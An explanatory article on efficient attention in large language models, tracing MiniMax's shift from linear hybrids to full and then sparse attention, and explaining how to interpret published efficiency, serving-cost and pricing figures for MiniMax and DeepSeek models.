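Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, may have made a similar choice with OLMo Hybrid, which replaces some attention layers with recurrent layers that keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. The evidence is thin, though. A reader of Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, commented that hybrid designs are twice as efficient to pretrain but that open serving software cancels the gain. The reader listed workarounds, including turning off an optimisation and storing the cache in four-byte numbers, but gave no measurements. If the reader is right, the problem lies in the software, which developers can fix without retraining the model.

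## Quality losses that pretraining metrics miss

The Chinese developer MiniMax built two large models in which most attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing cache. The company then went back to full attention and later adopted sparse attention.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | 46 billion | Seven linear layers for each full one |
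| M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion | 46 billion | Same as Text-01 |
| M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion | 10 billion | Full in every layer |
| M3 | June 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | Sparse |
| M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Sparse in every layer |

Text-01 looked as good as a full-attention model on the benchmarks of its time, but MiniMax later reported a weakness that those benchmarks had not revealed.

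### Linear attention in Text-01 and M1

Linear attention drops the softmax, so it doesn't need a cache of all earlier keys and values. Each head can hold the past in a single matrix *S*, which it updates with every token:

*S*_t = γ × *S*_(t−1) + *v*_t · *k*_tᵀ

output = *S*_t · *q*_t

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of older tokens. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, *S* holds 16,384 numbers whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million, and the work per new token stays constant. But the whole past has to fit into those numbers, so the head can't easily recall one exact detail from far back. MiniMax therefore put a full-attention layer after every seven layers of its own version, Lightning Attention.

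By the measure of loss per training FLOP, this hybrid was the better design. For *MiniMax-01* (2025), the company trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, in texts of 8,192 tokens, and fitted the loss to the training compute *C*:

full attention: 3.71 × *C*^(−0.0798)

hybrid: 3.48 × *C*^(−0.0763)

At equal compute, the hybrid reached a lower loss because the FLOPs it saved on attention went to more parameters and training tokens. Its exponent is slightly smaller, so its lead shrinks as compute grows. One likely reason is that attention uses a smaller share of the compute in wider models, which leaves less to save.

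M1 added reinforcement learning to this architecture. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the model needs about a quarter of the FLOPs DeepSeek-R1 uses to generate 100,000 tokens. On MRCR, a long-input benchmark, M1 scored 73.4 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 35.8 for R1 and 51.5 for R1's May 2025 update. On the AIME 2025 maths competition it scored 76.9, between R1's 70.0 and the update's 87.5. The models also differ in data, size and training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the attention design.

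### Why M2 went back to full attention

When M2 came out with full attention in all 62 layers, many users asked why. MiniMax (2025) answered in a blog post. The company's own version, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, lists Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, as the author.

The main reason was quality. The hybrid had matched full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and the long-text benchmark LongBench, but at a larger scale it showed clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning. This is reasoning in which the model has to chain several facts together, for example by finding who signed a contract and then looking up that person's employer elsewhere in the text. MiniMax published no scores for these deficits and did not name the tests that exposed them.

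The company then built proxy tests for the weakness that took less compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. It did not trust the result, because it had not checked whether the proxies still predicted real performance at a larger scale. Harder tasks also need far more compute to distinguish a real difference from chance, and a result from last month's training data might reverse on this month's. MiniMax did not support these statements about method with data.

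MiniMax did publish evidence of a numerical problem that had appeared during reinforcement learning. In M1, the token probabilities from the training software and the serving software had a correlation of only a little over 0.9, and the model's rewards stopped improving. Engineers traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer. Computing that layer in 32-bit numbers raised the correlation above 0.99, and training worked again. The problem had not occurred in models with full attention, but those models were also smaller and had no experts. Every language model has an output layer, so this is weak evidence against linear attention in particular.

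MiniMax's complaint about software has a clearer link to the design. Many linear-attention architectures are memory-bound even in training. In serving, the matrix *S* causes trouble with features that operators rely on:

- Prefix caching: *S* blends all tokens so far, so a server that has processed 8,000 tokens can't trim the matrix back to the first 5,000. It needs a copy saved at exactly that point.
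- Speculative decoding: when the main model rejects a drafted token, the server has to restore the matrix from before the draft.
- Low precision: each update starts from the previous matrix, so rounding errors carry over to later tokens. MiniMax reports that linear attention is far more sensitive to precision than full attention, but gives no measurements.

M2 avoided all of this. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025) announced that SGLang could serve the model from the day of its release.

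### The failed conversion to sliding windows

MiniMax had also tried to convert a trained full-attention model into one with sliding windows. It continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, varying the proportion of sliding-window layers and applying windows to either some heads or whole layers. The blog post reported only that quality fell noticeably as texts got longer. Seven months later, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reported scores for models the size of M2.

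| Test after pretraining | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several lookups, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into English from a reference in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

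RULER is a set of synthetic tasks on long texts. A lab that tested only short questions, or only texts up to 32,000 tokens, would have concluded that the windows did not reduce quality.

Results for the fine-tuned versions were more mixed. The window model scored lower on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (50.2 against 54.7) and much lower on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company (21.0 against 32.5), but higher on similar tasks for a shop (67.5 against 62.3). Some differences were tiny, such as the 1.9-point gap on GAIA, a 103-question test of general assistants, which amounts to two questions.

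Sun's explanation is that the attention heads that look things up far back in the text form early in pretraining, and further training hardly changes them. Limiting such a head to an attention window disables it. The team could search for these heads and leave them intact, but saw no way to find them all.

This would fit with Xiaomi's better experience. Its test models had window layers from the start of training, so the full-attention layers could learn to handle long-range attention before any head's role was fixed. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* also attributes much of the better result to the learned sink. MiniMax tried sinks too and concluded that they were not the issue.

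### How MiniMax Sparse Attention selects text

M3 uses MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), which keeps the softmax and the grouped-query attention of M2. Sun is among the authors of the paper on it. In the paper's main test model, 64 query heads form four groups, and the heads in a group share one key-value head. For each new token, a layer works as follows:

1. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens.
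2. An index, a small extra component, gives each group one short query of its own and each earlier token one short key that all groups share. The dot product of the two, divided by √*d*, is the token's score.
3. Each block takes the highest score among its tokens, so a single relevant token is enough to bring in the whole block.
4. Each group keeps its 16 best blocks. The block that contains the new token always takes one of the 16 places, so a head can't lose sight of the words just before it.
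5. The group's 16 heads run ordinary attention over the selected blocks, at most 2,048 tokens.

DeepSeek's sparse attention selects single tokens and uses one selection for all heads, whereas MSA selects whole blocks and its groups of heads can attend to four different places at once. Most of MSA's speed comes from reading whole blocks, which suits the chips better.

As in DeepSeek's design, an auxiliary loss trains the index to imitate the real attention. MiniMax averages it over all tokens and groups:

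KL(*P* ‖ *P*_index)

*P* is the group's average attention across heads to each selected token, and *P*_index is the softmax of the index scores over the same tokens. MiniMax stops the signal that trains *P*_index to imitate *P* from reaching the rest of the model. In trials where the signal did reach it, large spikes destabilized training within a few hundred steps, and even in stable runs the scores on short tasks slowly fell. The team suspects that the model's attention was becoming simpler because that made it easier to imitate.

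Training starts with a warm-up of 40 billion tokens, during which the layers use full attention and the index learns from all of it. Attention weights change fastest at the beginning, and an untrained index would send the heads to nearly random blocks. After the warm-up, the auxiliary loss covers only the blocks the index has chosen, so passages the index misses don't affect this loss.

An early experiment on a model with 10.5 billion total parameters compared ways of training the index. The team first let the index contribute directly to the layer's output so that the next-token loss could train it. With the index trained on this loss alone, the model kept its ability on short texts but retrieved poorly from long ones. Training the index on only the auxiliary loss improved retrieval but reduced short-text ability. Using both losses worked best, until the warm-up made the index's extra output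 unnecessary.

### The matched test against GQA

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (MSA) compares three models of the same shape, each with 109 billion total parameters, 6 billion active parameters and a budget of 3 trillion tokens. The first uses full grouped-query attention. The second trains from scratch with MSA after the warm-up. The third trains with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then converts to MSA for the last 400 billion.

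The loss curves of the full-attention model and the MSA model trained from scratch nearly coincide throughout training, including the last 50 billion tokens. MiniMax shows the curves only as a chart.

| Test | Context | Full attention | MSA from scratch | Converted to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Short | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH | Short | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Short | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
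| HumanEval | Short | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER | 8,000 | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER | 32,000 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER | 128,000 | 72.0 | – | 72.1 |
| HELMET (long-text tasks) | 128,000 | 46.5 | – | 45.9 |

The model trained from scratch did at least as well as full attention on most tests, though some of its leads are hard to attribute to the difference in attention. On one test of reading web pages, it scored 68.4, against 55.6 for full attention. Gaps that large suggest that two training runs can differ substantially for other reasons. If so, a deficit of two or three points also means little.

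The scores at 128,000 tokens come only from the converted model, after it was trained on about 140 billion more tokens of long text. Overall, it was level with full attention. It gained 2.2 points on looking up planted facts and 2.4 on learning from examples in the prompt. It lost 2.1 on ranking and using retrieved documents, 1.4 on counting words, and 1.0 each on question answering and on following a chain of variable assignments. The losses are mainly on tasks that combine several pieces of text, similar to the linear hybrid's multi-hop weakness, but each is small and comes from a single pair of models.

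The budget of 2,048 tokens per group covers a quarter of an 8,000-token text, 1.6% of a 128,000-token text and 0.2% of the million tokens that M3 accepts. The comparison stops at 128,000 tokens, so it omits the lengths where selection is hardest. The paper reports a remaining gap in long-context retrieval and leaves reinforcement learning and use in agents to later work. In M3's release post, MiniMax wrote that MSA matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" but did not list the exceptions.

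MiniMax also tested whether learning what to select works better than a fixed selection. It trained a model with the same token budget as MSA that always selected the first block of the text and the most recent tokens. On text from agent tasks, this model had higher perplexity than MSA throughout training.

### Why the average can stay the same

Pretraining loss averages over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict from the sentence or paragraph they appear in. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on something far back, and a more efficient attention design cuts the probability of predicting it correctly from 90% to 4.5%. The loss on that token rises by ln 20, about 3.0, but the average rises by only 0.003. That difference is easy to miss, even though the model now fails almost every time it needs the distant passage. In the copying test by Leng and colleagues, for example, a model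 with shared caches was worse at repeating earlier text despite a lower average loss.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* by comparing full attention with six hybrids. Every other layer in a hybrid used either a sliding window (of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens) or one of three designs that keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, including Lightning Attention. The researchers measured ordinary validation loss and LongPPL, a perplexity that counts only the tokens for which distant context makes a large difference.

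The loss curves of all seven designs were nearly identical. Their LongPPL curves were far apart early in training, with the 2,048-token window clearly the worst, but converged as training went on. To find which layers used distant context, the team limited layers in the trained models to about 2,048 tokens of context. Limiting the full-attention layers made LongPPL much worse, while limiting the others had little effect, even in designs that can in principle retain information from the whole text.

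Qiao and colleagues conclude that the efficient layers mainly affect how fast the full-attention layers learn to retrieve distant information. A large window contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training puts little pressure on the full-attention layers to use text beyond it. In the runs with 2,048-token windows, the heads that retrieve distant facts formed later. This supports Xiaomi's guess about why its 512-token window did worse on long texts than its 128-token window.

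Their clearest example of a quality difference that did not show up in validation loss is an improvement. They removed the position signal from the full-attention layers of the hybrid with 128-token windows, which left validation loss nearly unchanged. In a model with 0.66 billion parameters, the average over 19 short-text benchmarks stayed at 41.3, but the RULER score at 16,000 tokens rose from 46.1 to 52.9.

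Qiao and colleagues saw the gaps close with more training, while MiniMax saw a gap open in larger models. Qiao and colleagues' experiments used at most 100 billion training tokens and texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, and half of the layers had full attention, compared with one in eight in Text-01. LongPPL also measures whether a model can use distant context to predict a token, which may be easier than chaining several facts. Neither result rules out the other, and only MiniMax has the data to show how large its gap was.

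### Whether the obstacle was infrastructure

tscholak (2025), whose team builds hybrid models, was among those who objected when many readers took M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* argues that MiniMax had not said this. The post on M2 describes immature software as a large part of the problem and calls the difficulties with precision, caching and speculative decoding solvable. On this view, MiniMax retreated from efficient attention because of timing.

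MiniMax's next steps partly support this. For M3, it wrote its own GPU programs for selecting blocks and attending to them. It released M4 in early December 2026 and plans to publish the weights within weeks, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). All 68 of M4's attention layers use a second version of MSA. MiniMax reports that the new version needs a quarter of the cache per token, partly because it uses multi-query attention, and that the server keeps most of that cache on solid-state drives while the model is writing. The company also says it weighs inference efficiency as heavily as training efficiency because reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30% to 40% of its research compute.

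Once MiniMax had the engineers and the time, it chose a design that lets every head attend to any part of the text, rather than returning to linear attention. The design keeps the softmax and the ordinary cache so that MiniMax could reuse existing software. Better software would not have helped the converted window model either, because its window layers could no longer attend to most of a long text.

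## How to read a published efficiency claim

MiniMax reports that its sparse attention needs 28.4 times fewer operations than full attention, processes prompts 14.2 times as fast and generates answers 7.6 times as fast, all for the same layer at the same text length. Published claims differ this much because "efficiency" can refer to several measures, and each depends on text length, number formats, workload and the model chosen for comparison.

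### Three meanings of efficiency

Training compute to reach a loss is the number of FLOPs needed to bring a model's pretraining loss to a given level. Tian and colleagues used this measure when their mixture-of-experts model beat a dense model while using a seventh of the compute.

Training compute to reach a capability is the number of FLOPs needed to reach a given score on tests of what the model can do. It reflects gains from every stage of training, including reinforcement learning, which raises scores without changing the loss of the base model.

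The cost to serve a capability is what an operator spends to answer requests at a given quality.

| | Compute to reach a loss | Compute to reach a capability | Cost to serve a capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Loss on a given text | Score on given tests | Score, workload and speed for each user |
| Unit | Training FLOPs | Training FLOPs | Dollars or chip time per task |
| Counts better post-training | No | Yes | Yes |
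| Counts smaller caches and faster serving software | No | No | Yes |

A design can improve one measure and worsen another. Multi-query attention makes a model cheaper to serve but slightly raises its loss, while DeepSeek's extra residual streams lower the loss but add memory traffic during serving. Gains from post-training appear only in the second and third columns. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better synthetic tasks and practice environments, since DeepSeek left the training algorithms unchanged.

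Serving cost is also easy to understate, because most published figures are per token and users pay for whole tasks. A model that costs half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens costs 50% more per task. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to accept an effort level from 1 to 100, and its paid service offers settings of 50, 75 and 100. If a lab published a test score from the highest setting next to a price per token, a buyer could not work out from those two figures what that score costs.

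### Operations and measured time

The 28.4 in MiniMax's claim is a calculation. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* gives the attention FLOPs per token, averaged over a text of *N* tokens, as

full attention: 2 × *H* × *d* × *N*

sparse attention: *G* × *d* × *N* + 4 × *H* × *d* × 2,048

Here *H* = 64 is the number of query heads, *G* = 4 is the number of groups that search separately, and *d* = 128 is the length of a key. The formula allows a different length for the search keys, but 128 reproduces MiniMax's result. The first term of the sparse formula is the search through all earlier tokens, and the second is attention over the 2,048 tokens selected.

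| Text length | Reduction in attention FLOPs |
|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 1.9 times |
| 32,768 tokens | 6.4 times |
| 131,072 tokens | 16 times |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 28.4 times |

At a million tokens, the search accounts for 89% of what remains. The search grows with text length in the same way as full attention, so the reduction can never exceed 32-fold. Below about 4,200 tokens, the formula gives no saving.

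The 14.2 and 7.6 figures were measured on an H800. In prefill, the sparse layer does 28.4 times less arithmetic but takes only 14.2 times less time, so it computes at about half the rate of full attention. MiniMax attributes the difference to less regular memory access and to building the index, selecting blocks, regrouping queries and balancing uneven loads.

The result also depends on MiniMax's custom software. At 512,000 tokens, its program for selecting the best blocks took 7.9 milliseconds, compared with 33.8 for the standard routine in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its attention program goes through the text block by block, gathering all the queries that chose each block. MiniMax estimates that this raises the arithmetic intensity from about 16 FLOPs per byte to about 85. An operator with ordinary software would get the same 28.4 but a smaller speedup.

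Decoding speeds up less because memory traffic limits it. For every earlier token, full attention in this model reads a key and a value for each of four heads, or 1,024 numbers in total. The sparse layer reads one search key of 128 numbers, and reading the selected blocks adds less than 2% to that at a million tokens. If every number takes two bytes, the sparse layer reads 7.9 times fewer bytes than full attention. That is close to the measured speedup of 7.6, which an operation count can't predict.

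MiniMax's teaser for M3, the first large model with this attention, gave different figures again: 9.7 times faster in prefill and 15.6 times in decode. The teaser compared M3 with its predecessor M2, whereas the paper compares two layers with identical heads. M2's layers have 48 query heads and eight key-value heads. If M3's layers have the shape of those in the paper, M2 reads twice as much cache per token as the paper's full-attention baseline, which would raise the paper's decode figure from 7.9 to 15.8. M2 would also do only three quarters as much attention arithmetic in prefill, which would lower the prefill figure from 14.2 to 10.7. M3's larger feed-forward layers could account for the remaining difference. These estimates are close to the teaser's figures, but how MiniMax measured them is a guess.

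On this reading, the M3 decode figure is twice as high mainly because M2 had a larger cache. Both pairs of numbers are legitimate. The paper's pair measures the effect of sparse attention alone, and the teaser's pair measures what a customer gains by switching models.

Making attention faster speeds up the whole model by a smaller factor. In NVIDIA's measurements of DeepSeek-R1, attention took 91% of the time in a prefill layer at 128,000 tokens. If attention were 14.2 times as fast, the layer would be 6.5 times as fast.

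### V4-Pro on short texts

DeepSeek's best-known efficiency figure for V4-Pro is that, with a million tokens of context, it needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2. On a very short text, V4-Pro should need about 1.3 times as many operations as V3.2, because it has more active parameters (49 billion against 37 billion) and there is hardly any attention work to save.

The estimate that reproduced the 27% from the two models' dimensions also works at other lengths. The figures are in billions of eight-bit-equivalent operations per new token.

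| Context | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4-Pro as a share of V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 77 | 102 | 131% |
| 1,000 tokens | 109 | 106 | 97% |
| 8,000 tokens | 152 | 120 | 79% |
| 128,000 tokens | 272 | 142 | 52% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1,143 | 307 | 27% |

V4-Pro and V3.2 use the same amount of arithmetic at an estimated context length of about 900 tokens, assuming that attention runs in sixteen bits. Counting attention in eight bits would raise that length to about 1,600 tokens. Under either assumption, V4-Pro uses more arithmetic than V3.2 for a short question and less for almost anything longer. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median step read 119,000 tokens from the cache, and at that length V4-Pro needs about half as many operations as V3.2. The saving of nearly three quarters applies to a context eight times as long.

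These figures are operation counts, so they have the weakness that MiniMax's measurements exposed. They also compare models of different quality. V4-Pro needs 30% more arithmetic than V3.2 on short texts, but its base model scored 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, against 65.5 for V3.2's.

### How many bits an operation has

The 27% is measured in eight-bit equivalents, which count a four-bit operation as half an operation. The convention makes sense for a chip that does four-bit arithmetic twice as fast as eight-bit. It can mislead on a chip that doesn't, or when a reader compares two charts that use different units. In the report on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek gives sixteen-bit operations a weight of 1, eight-bit operations 0.5 and four-bit operations 0.25. The ratios between formats are the same as in V4's units, but every model's total is half as large.

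The choice of weights has a modest effect on V4's figures.

| Way of counting, at a million tokens | V4-Pro as a share of V3.2 | V4-Flash as a share of V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by number of bits | 27% | 10% |
| Every operation counts the same | 27% | 12% |
| Four-bit operations run at eight-bit speed | 32% | 14% |

The middle row barely differs for V4-Pro because weighting halves the compute counted for V4's four-bit search but doubles it for sixteen-bit attention, and the two effects roughly cancel. The bottom row describes a chip without four-bit arithmetic, such as the H800. DeepSeek was careful with its published 27%, which fits an estimate that counts V4's four-bit experts at eight-bit speed, as current chips run them.

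The two sides of a hardware comparison can also use different numerical precision. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as 68% cheaper to serve on NVIDIA's GB200 rack than on a B200. Part of that saving comes from lower precision, because the GB200 result uses four-bit weights and the B200 result uses eight-bit weights. Serving the eight-bit version on a B300 with the same software was 25% cheaper than on the B200.

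### V4.1-Flash's base model against V4-Pro's

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes its base model as comparable to V4-Pro's while "using only 1/3 total parameters and 1/4 activated parameters". The 1/3 figure leaves out the lookup tables for phrases.

| | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters without lookup tables | 552 billion | 1.6 trillion | 35% |
| Total parameters with lookup tables | 748 billion | 1.6 trillion | 47% |
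| Active parameters per input token | 8 billion | 49 billion | 16% |
| Active parameters per output token | 16 billion | 49 billion | 33% |
| Pretraining tokens | 45 trillion | 33 trillion | 136% |
| Pretraining FLOPs, by the rule of six | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 45% |

The model uses 8 billion active parameters for each new input token and 16 billion for each output token. The average, 12 billion, is about a quarter of V4-Pro's 49 billion, but it assumes as many new input tokens as output tokens. In the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, the median step added 875 new input tokens and produced 214 output tokens, which gives an average of 9.6 billion active parameters, or about a fifth of V4-Pro's. A quarter is therefore too high for coding agents and too low for pretraining, where every token goes through all 40 layers and uses 16 billion.

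V4.1-Flash also trained on more text, so it used 45% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, not a quarter.

The word "comparable" should also be checked. V4.1-Flash scored lower than V4-Pro on 12 of 16 text benchmarks and higher on the other four, two of which test programming. Most gaps were small. The large ones were on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions (42.3 against 55.2), and on the long-text test LongBench-V2 (45.2 against 51.5). V4.1-Flash has fewer parameters, which may explain the SimpleQA gap, since a model stores facts in its parameters.

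Yet V4.1-Flash had the lower loss when DeepSeek measured bits per byte on its own documents, code and academic material. It did best on every set, with improvements of 5% to 10%. The two kinds of measurement therefore rank the base models differently. One possible reason is that V4.1-Flash's training text includes more recent code and was more strictly filtered, which would help on text from DeepSeek's daily work whatever the architecture.

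So the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the architecture. DeepSeek itself attributes the result partly to better training data. A matched test would train both designs on the same text, but at this size that costs about as much as training another flagship. MiniMax ran such a test for sparse attention, using three models of 109 billion parameters.

### What a measured serving cost depends on

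SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that times open models on real chips. It avoids many of the problems of operation counts and vendors' own tests, but its results depend on conditions too. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* set throughput for all users against speed for each user, the trade-off that batch size controls. The cost follows from throughput:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × cost of the chip per hour / (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

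For V4-Pro on GB200 chips, SemiAnalysis lists these results, which imply a chip cost of about $1.85 an hour.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 55,496 | $0.009 |
| 100 | 65,387 | $0.008 |
| 150 | 18,646 | $0.028 |
| 200 | 3,017 | $0.17 |

Doubling the speed from 100 to 200 tokens per second makes each token about 21 times as expensive. A company that quotes its lowest cost and its highest speed is describing two different ways of running the server. The table also lists a higher cost at 75 tokens per second than at 100, although the slower speed should cost no more. The two results come from different serving software, and InferenceX can only report configurations that someone has tested.

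The workload matters even more. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the cost at $0.30 per million tokens for single-turn chats with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, at 50 tokens per second per user. For coding-agent sessions at the same speed, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts it at $0.009. The B200 was cheaper still in the agent test, at roughly $0.0075, so the newer chip does not explain the gap. The B200 costs about 40 times as much per token in the chat test as in the agent test.

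The likely reason is that both tests divide cost by all tokens, including cached ones. Agents resend long histories that the server mostly reads from its cache, and these cheap tokens lower the average. Both numbers are correct, but a lab could appear to cut costs fortyfold by changing the test.

Serving software also improves after a model's release. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, followed V4-Pro for six weeks after its April 2026 release. On NVIDIA's B200, output per megawatt rose by about 1.7 times through software alone. On AMD's MI355X, the model first ran at one or two tokens per second for each user, too slow to be useful. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in under a month, mainly by replacing general-purpose routines with programs written for V4's layers, and partly by getting the four-bit weights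 to work.

The architecture did not change in those weeks. Comparing a new design on its first day with an older design that has been tuned for a year mostly measures the difference in tuning.

With the same workload, speed and chip on both sides, InferenceX offers a fair test of V4.1-Flash's serving cost.

| Chip | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | $0.011 | $0.004 |
| GB300 | $0.011 | $0.006 |
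| MI355X | $0.018 | $0.006 |

V4.1-Flash is about two to three times cheaper per token on coding-agent sessions. The spread probably reflects software as well as hardware, because V4.1-Flash cost $0.015 on the GB200, more than twice as much as on the GB300, a chip in the same family.

V4.1-Flash is cheaper than V4-Pro and scored higher on at least one test, Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 90.6, while SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports 87.9 for the August version of V4-Pro. This comparison comes close to measuring a fall in the cost of serving a capability, but it lacks the number of tokens each model used per task.

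### Prices

A model's price can reveal little about the cost of running it, as V4-Pro shows. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens at launch, then offered a 75% discount and made it permanent in May, as Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* (2026) reported. It raised the price again in August.

| Period in 2026 | Price per million output tokens | DeepSeek's explanation |
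|---|---|---|
| Launch in April | $3.48 | "constraints in high-end compute capacity" |
| Discount, permanent from May | $0.87 | – |
| From 16 August, peak hours | $3.96 | "to allocate resources more reasonably" |
| From 16 August, other hours | $1.98 | Same |

The launch explanation comes from Digital Pakistan and the August one from Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. DeepSeek gave no reason for the May cut. Reuters reported in *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* (2026) that the company would not say whether a larger supply of Huawei chips was behind it.

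A change in a model's price doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the cost of running it. V4-Pro's price fell to a quarter of its earlier level in the spring and rose more than fourfold in the summer. In between, DeepSeek kept the same architecture and added a module that speeds up decoding, so the cost of an output token had probably fallen. Shan and colleagues measured V4-Pro's cost at $0.156 per million output tokens in June, on NVIDIA's GB300 with 8,000-token prompts. The June price was 5.6 times that figure and the August peak price was 25 times. DeepSeek doesn't necessarily use such chips, so these multiples are not its profit margin, but they show how much a price can change while the architecture stays the same.

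The daily schedule is even clearer evidence. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists a token at twice the price between 06:00 and 10:00 UTC on a weekday as at 11:00. The model and the work are the same, and only the demand for chips differs.

Relative prices can still reveal something about an architecture. V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash at launch, and has cost three times as much since August. It has 3.8 times as many active parameters and needs about 2.7 times as many operations at a million tokens, so the August price ratio plausibly matches the ratio of running costs, while the launch ratio reflected scarcity.

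V4.1-Flash's prices also reflect its design. In its launch post for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek attributes the lower prices to the cost of serving and promises to pass the savings on. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives the new rates in yuan. Converted at about seven yuan to the dollar, the off-peak rates per million tokens compare with V4-Flash's as follows.

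| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | $0.007 | $0.003 | −59% |
| New input | $0.22 | $0.14 | −35% |
| Output | $0.66 | $0.57 | −13% |

The largest price cut is for cached input, where the new model stores an eighth as much, and the smallest is for output, where it has slightly more active parameters than V4-Flash. But V4.1-Flash's output still costs twice the $0.28 that V4-Flash's did before August. A buyer who compared July with October would see a price rise, even though the new architecture is cheaper to serve in most respects.

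### Serving gains and the pace of AI

Estimates of how fast AI is improving use the two training quantities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year.

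Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks the loss of OpenAI's base models by date. It leaves out training compute, so a drop in loss may come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. Pachocki's suggestion that AI could bring an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027 is also about pretraining.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluation organisation METR found a sevenfold speed-up since early 2026 in the same data, but this is also a change per year, not per FLOP. They add that standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Something must have changed, but we can't tell from the data whether the cause was a better method or a bigger budget.

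In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared capabilities with training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. V4-Pro's pretraining took about a tenth of that number.

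Kaplan adds that public estimates of this compute have typically been too high, which matters for any outsider who divides capability by estimated compute. If outsiders overestimated compute by the same factor for old and new models, their yearly rate of improvement is still correct. If they overestimated it more for recent models, progress has been faster than they calculated.

None of these publications measures the cost of serving. If a lab cut its KV cache to a tenth without changing its models' loss or test scores, none of the four measurements would change. A lab could also double the training compute of its next model and lower the loss, but make the model more expensive to run. So a headline about 28 times less attention compute or a 75% price cut isn't evidence that training has become more efficient, and neither figure should be multiplied by the sixfold yearly gain.

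More efficient inference can still speed up research indirectly, because labs run a lot of inference in their own research. MiniMax uses 30% to 40% of its research compute for reinforcement learning and evaluation. If all of that were inference, and a new architecture with a smaller cache halved the compute it needed, the company would free 15% to 20% of its research compute, enough to run 18% to 25% more experiments on the same hardware. The true gain would be lower, because reinforcement learning also includes training updates, which a smaller cache does little to speed up.

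How much the freed chips would speed up AI progress depends on whether chips or ideas limit research. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a lab would put those chips to good use.
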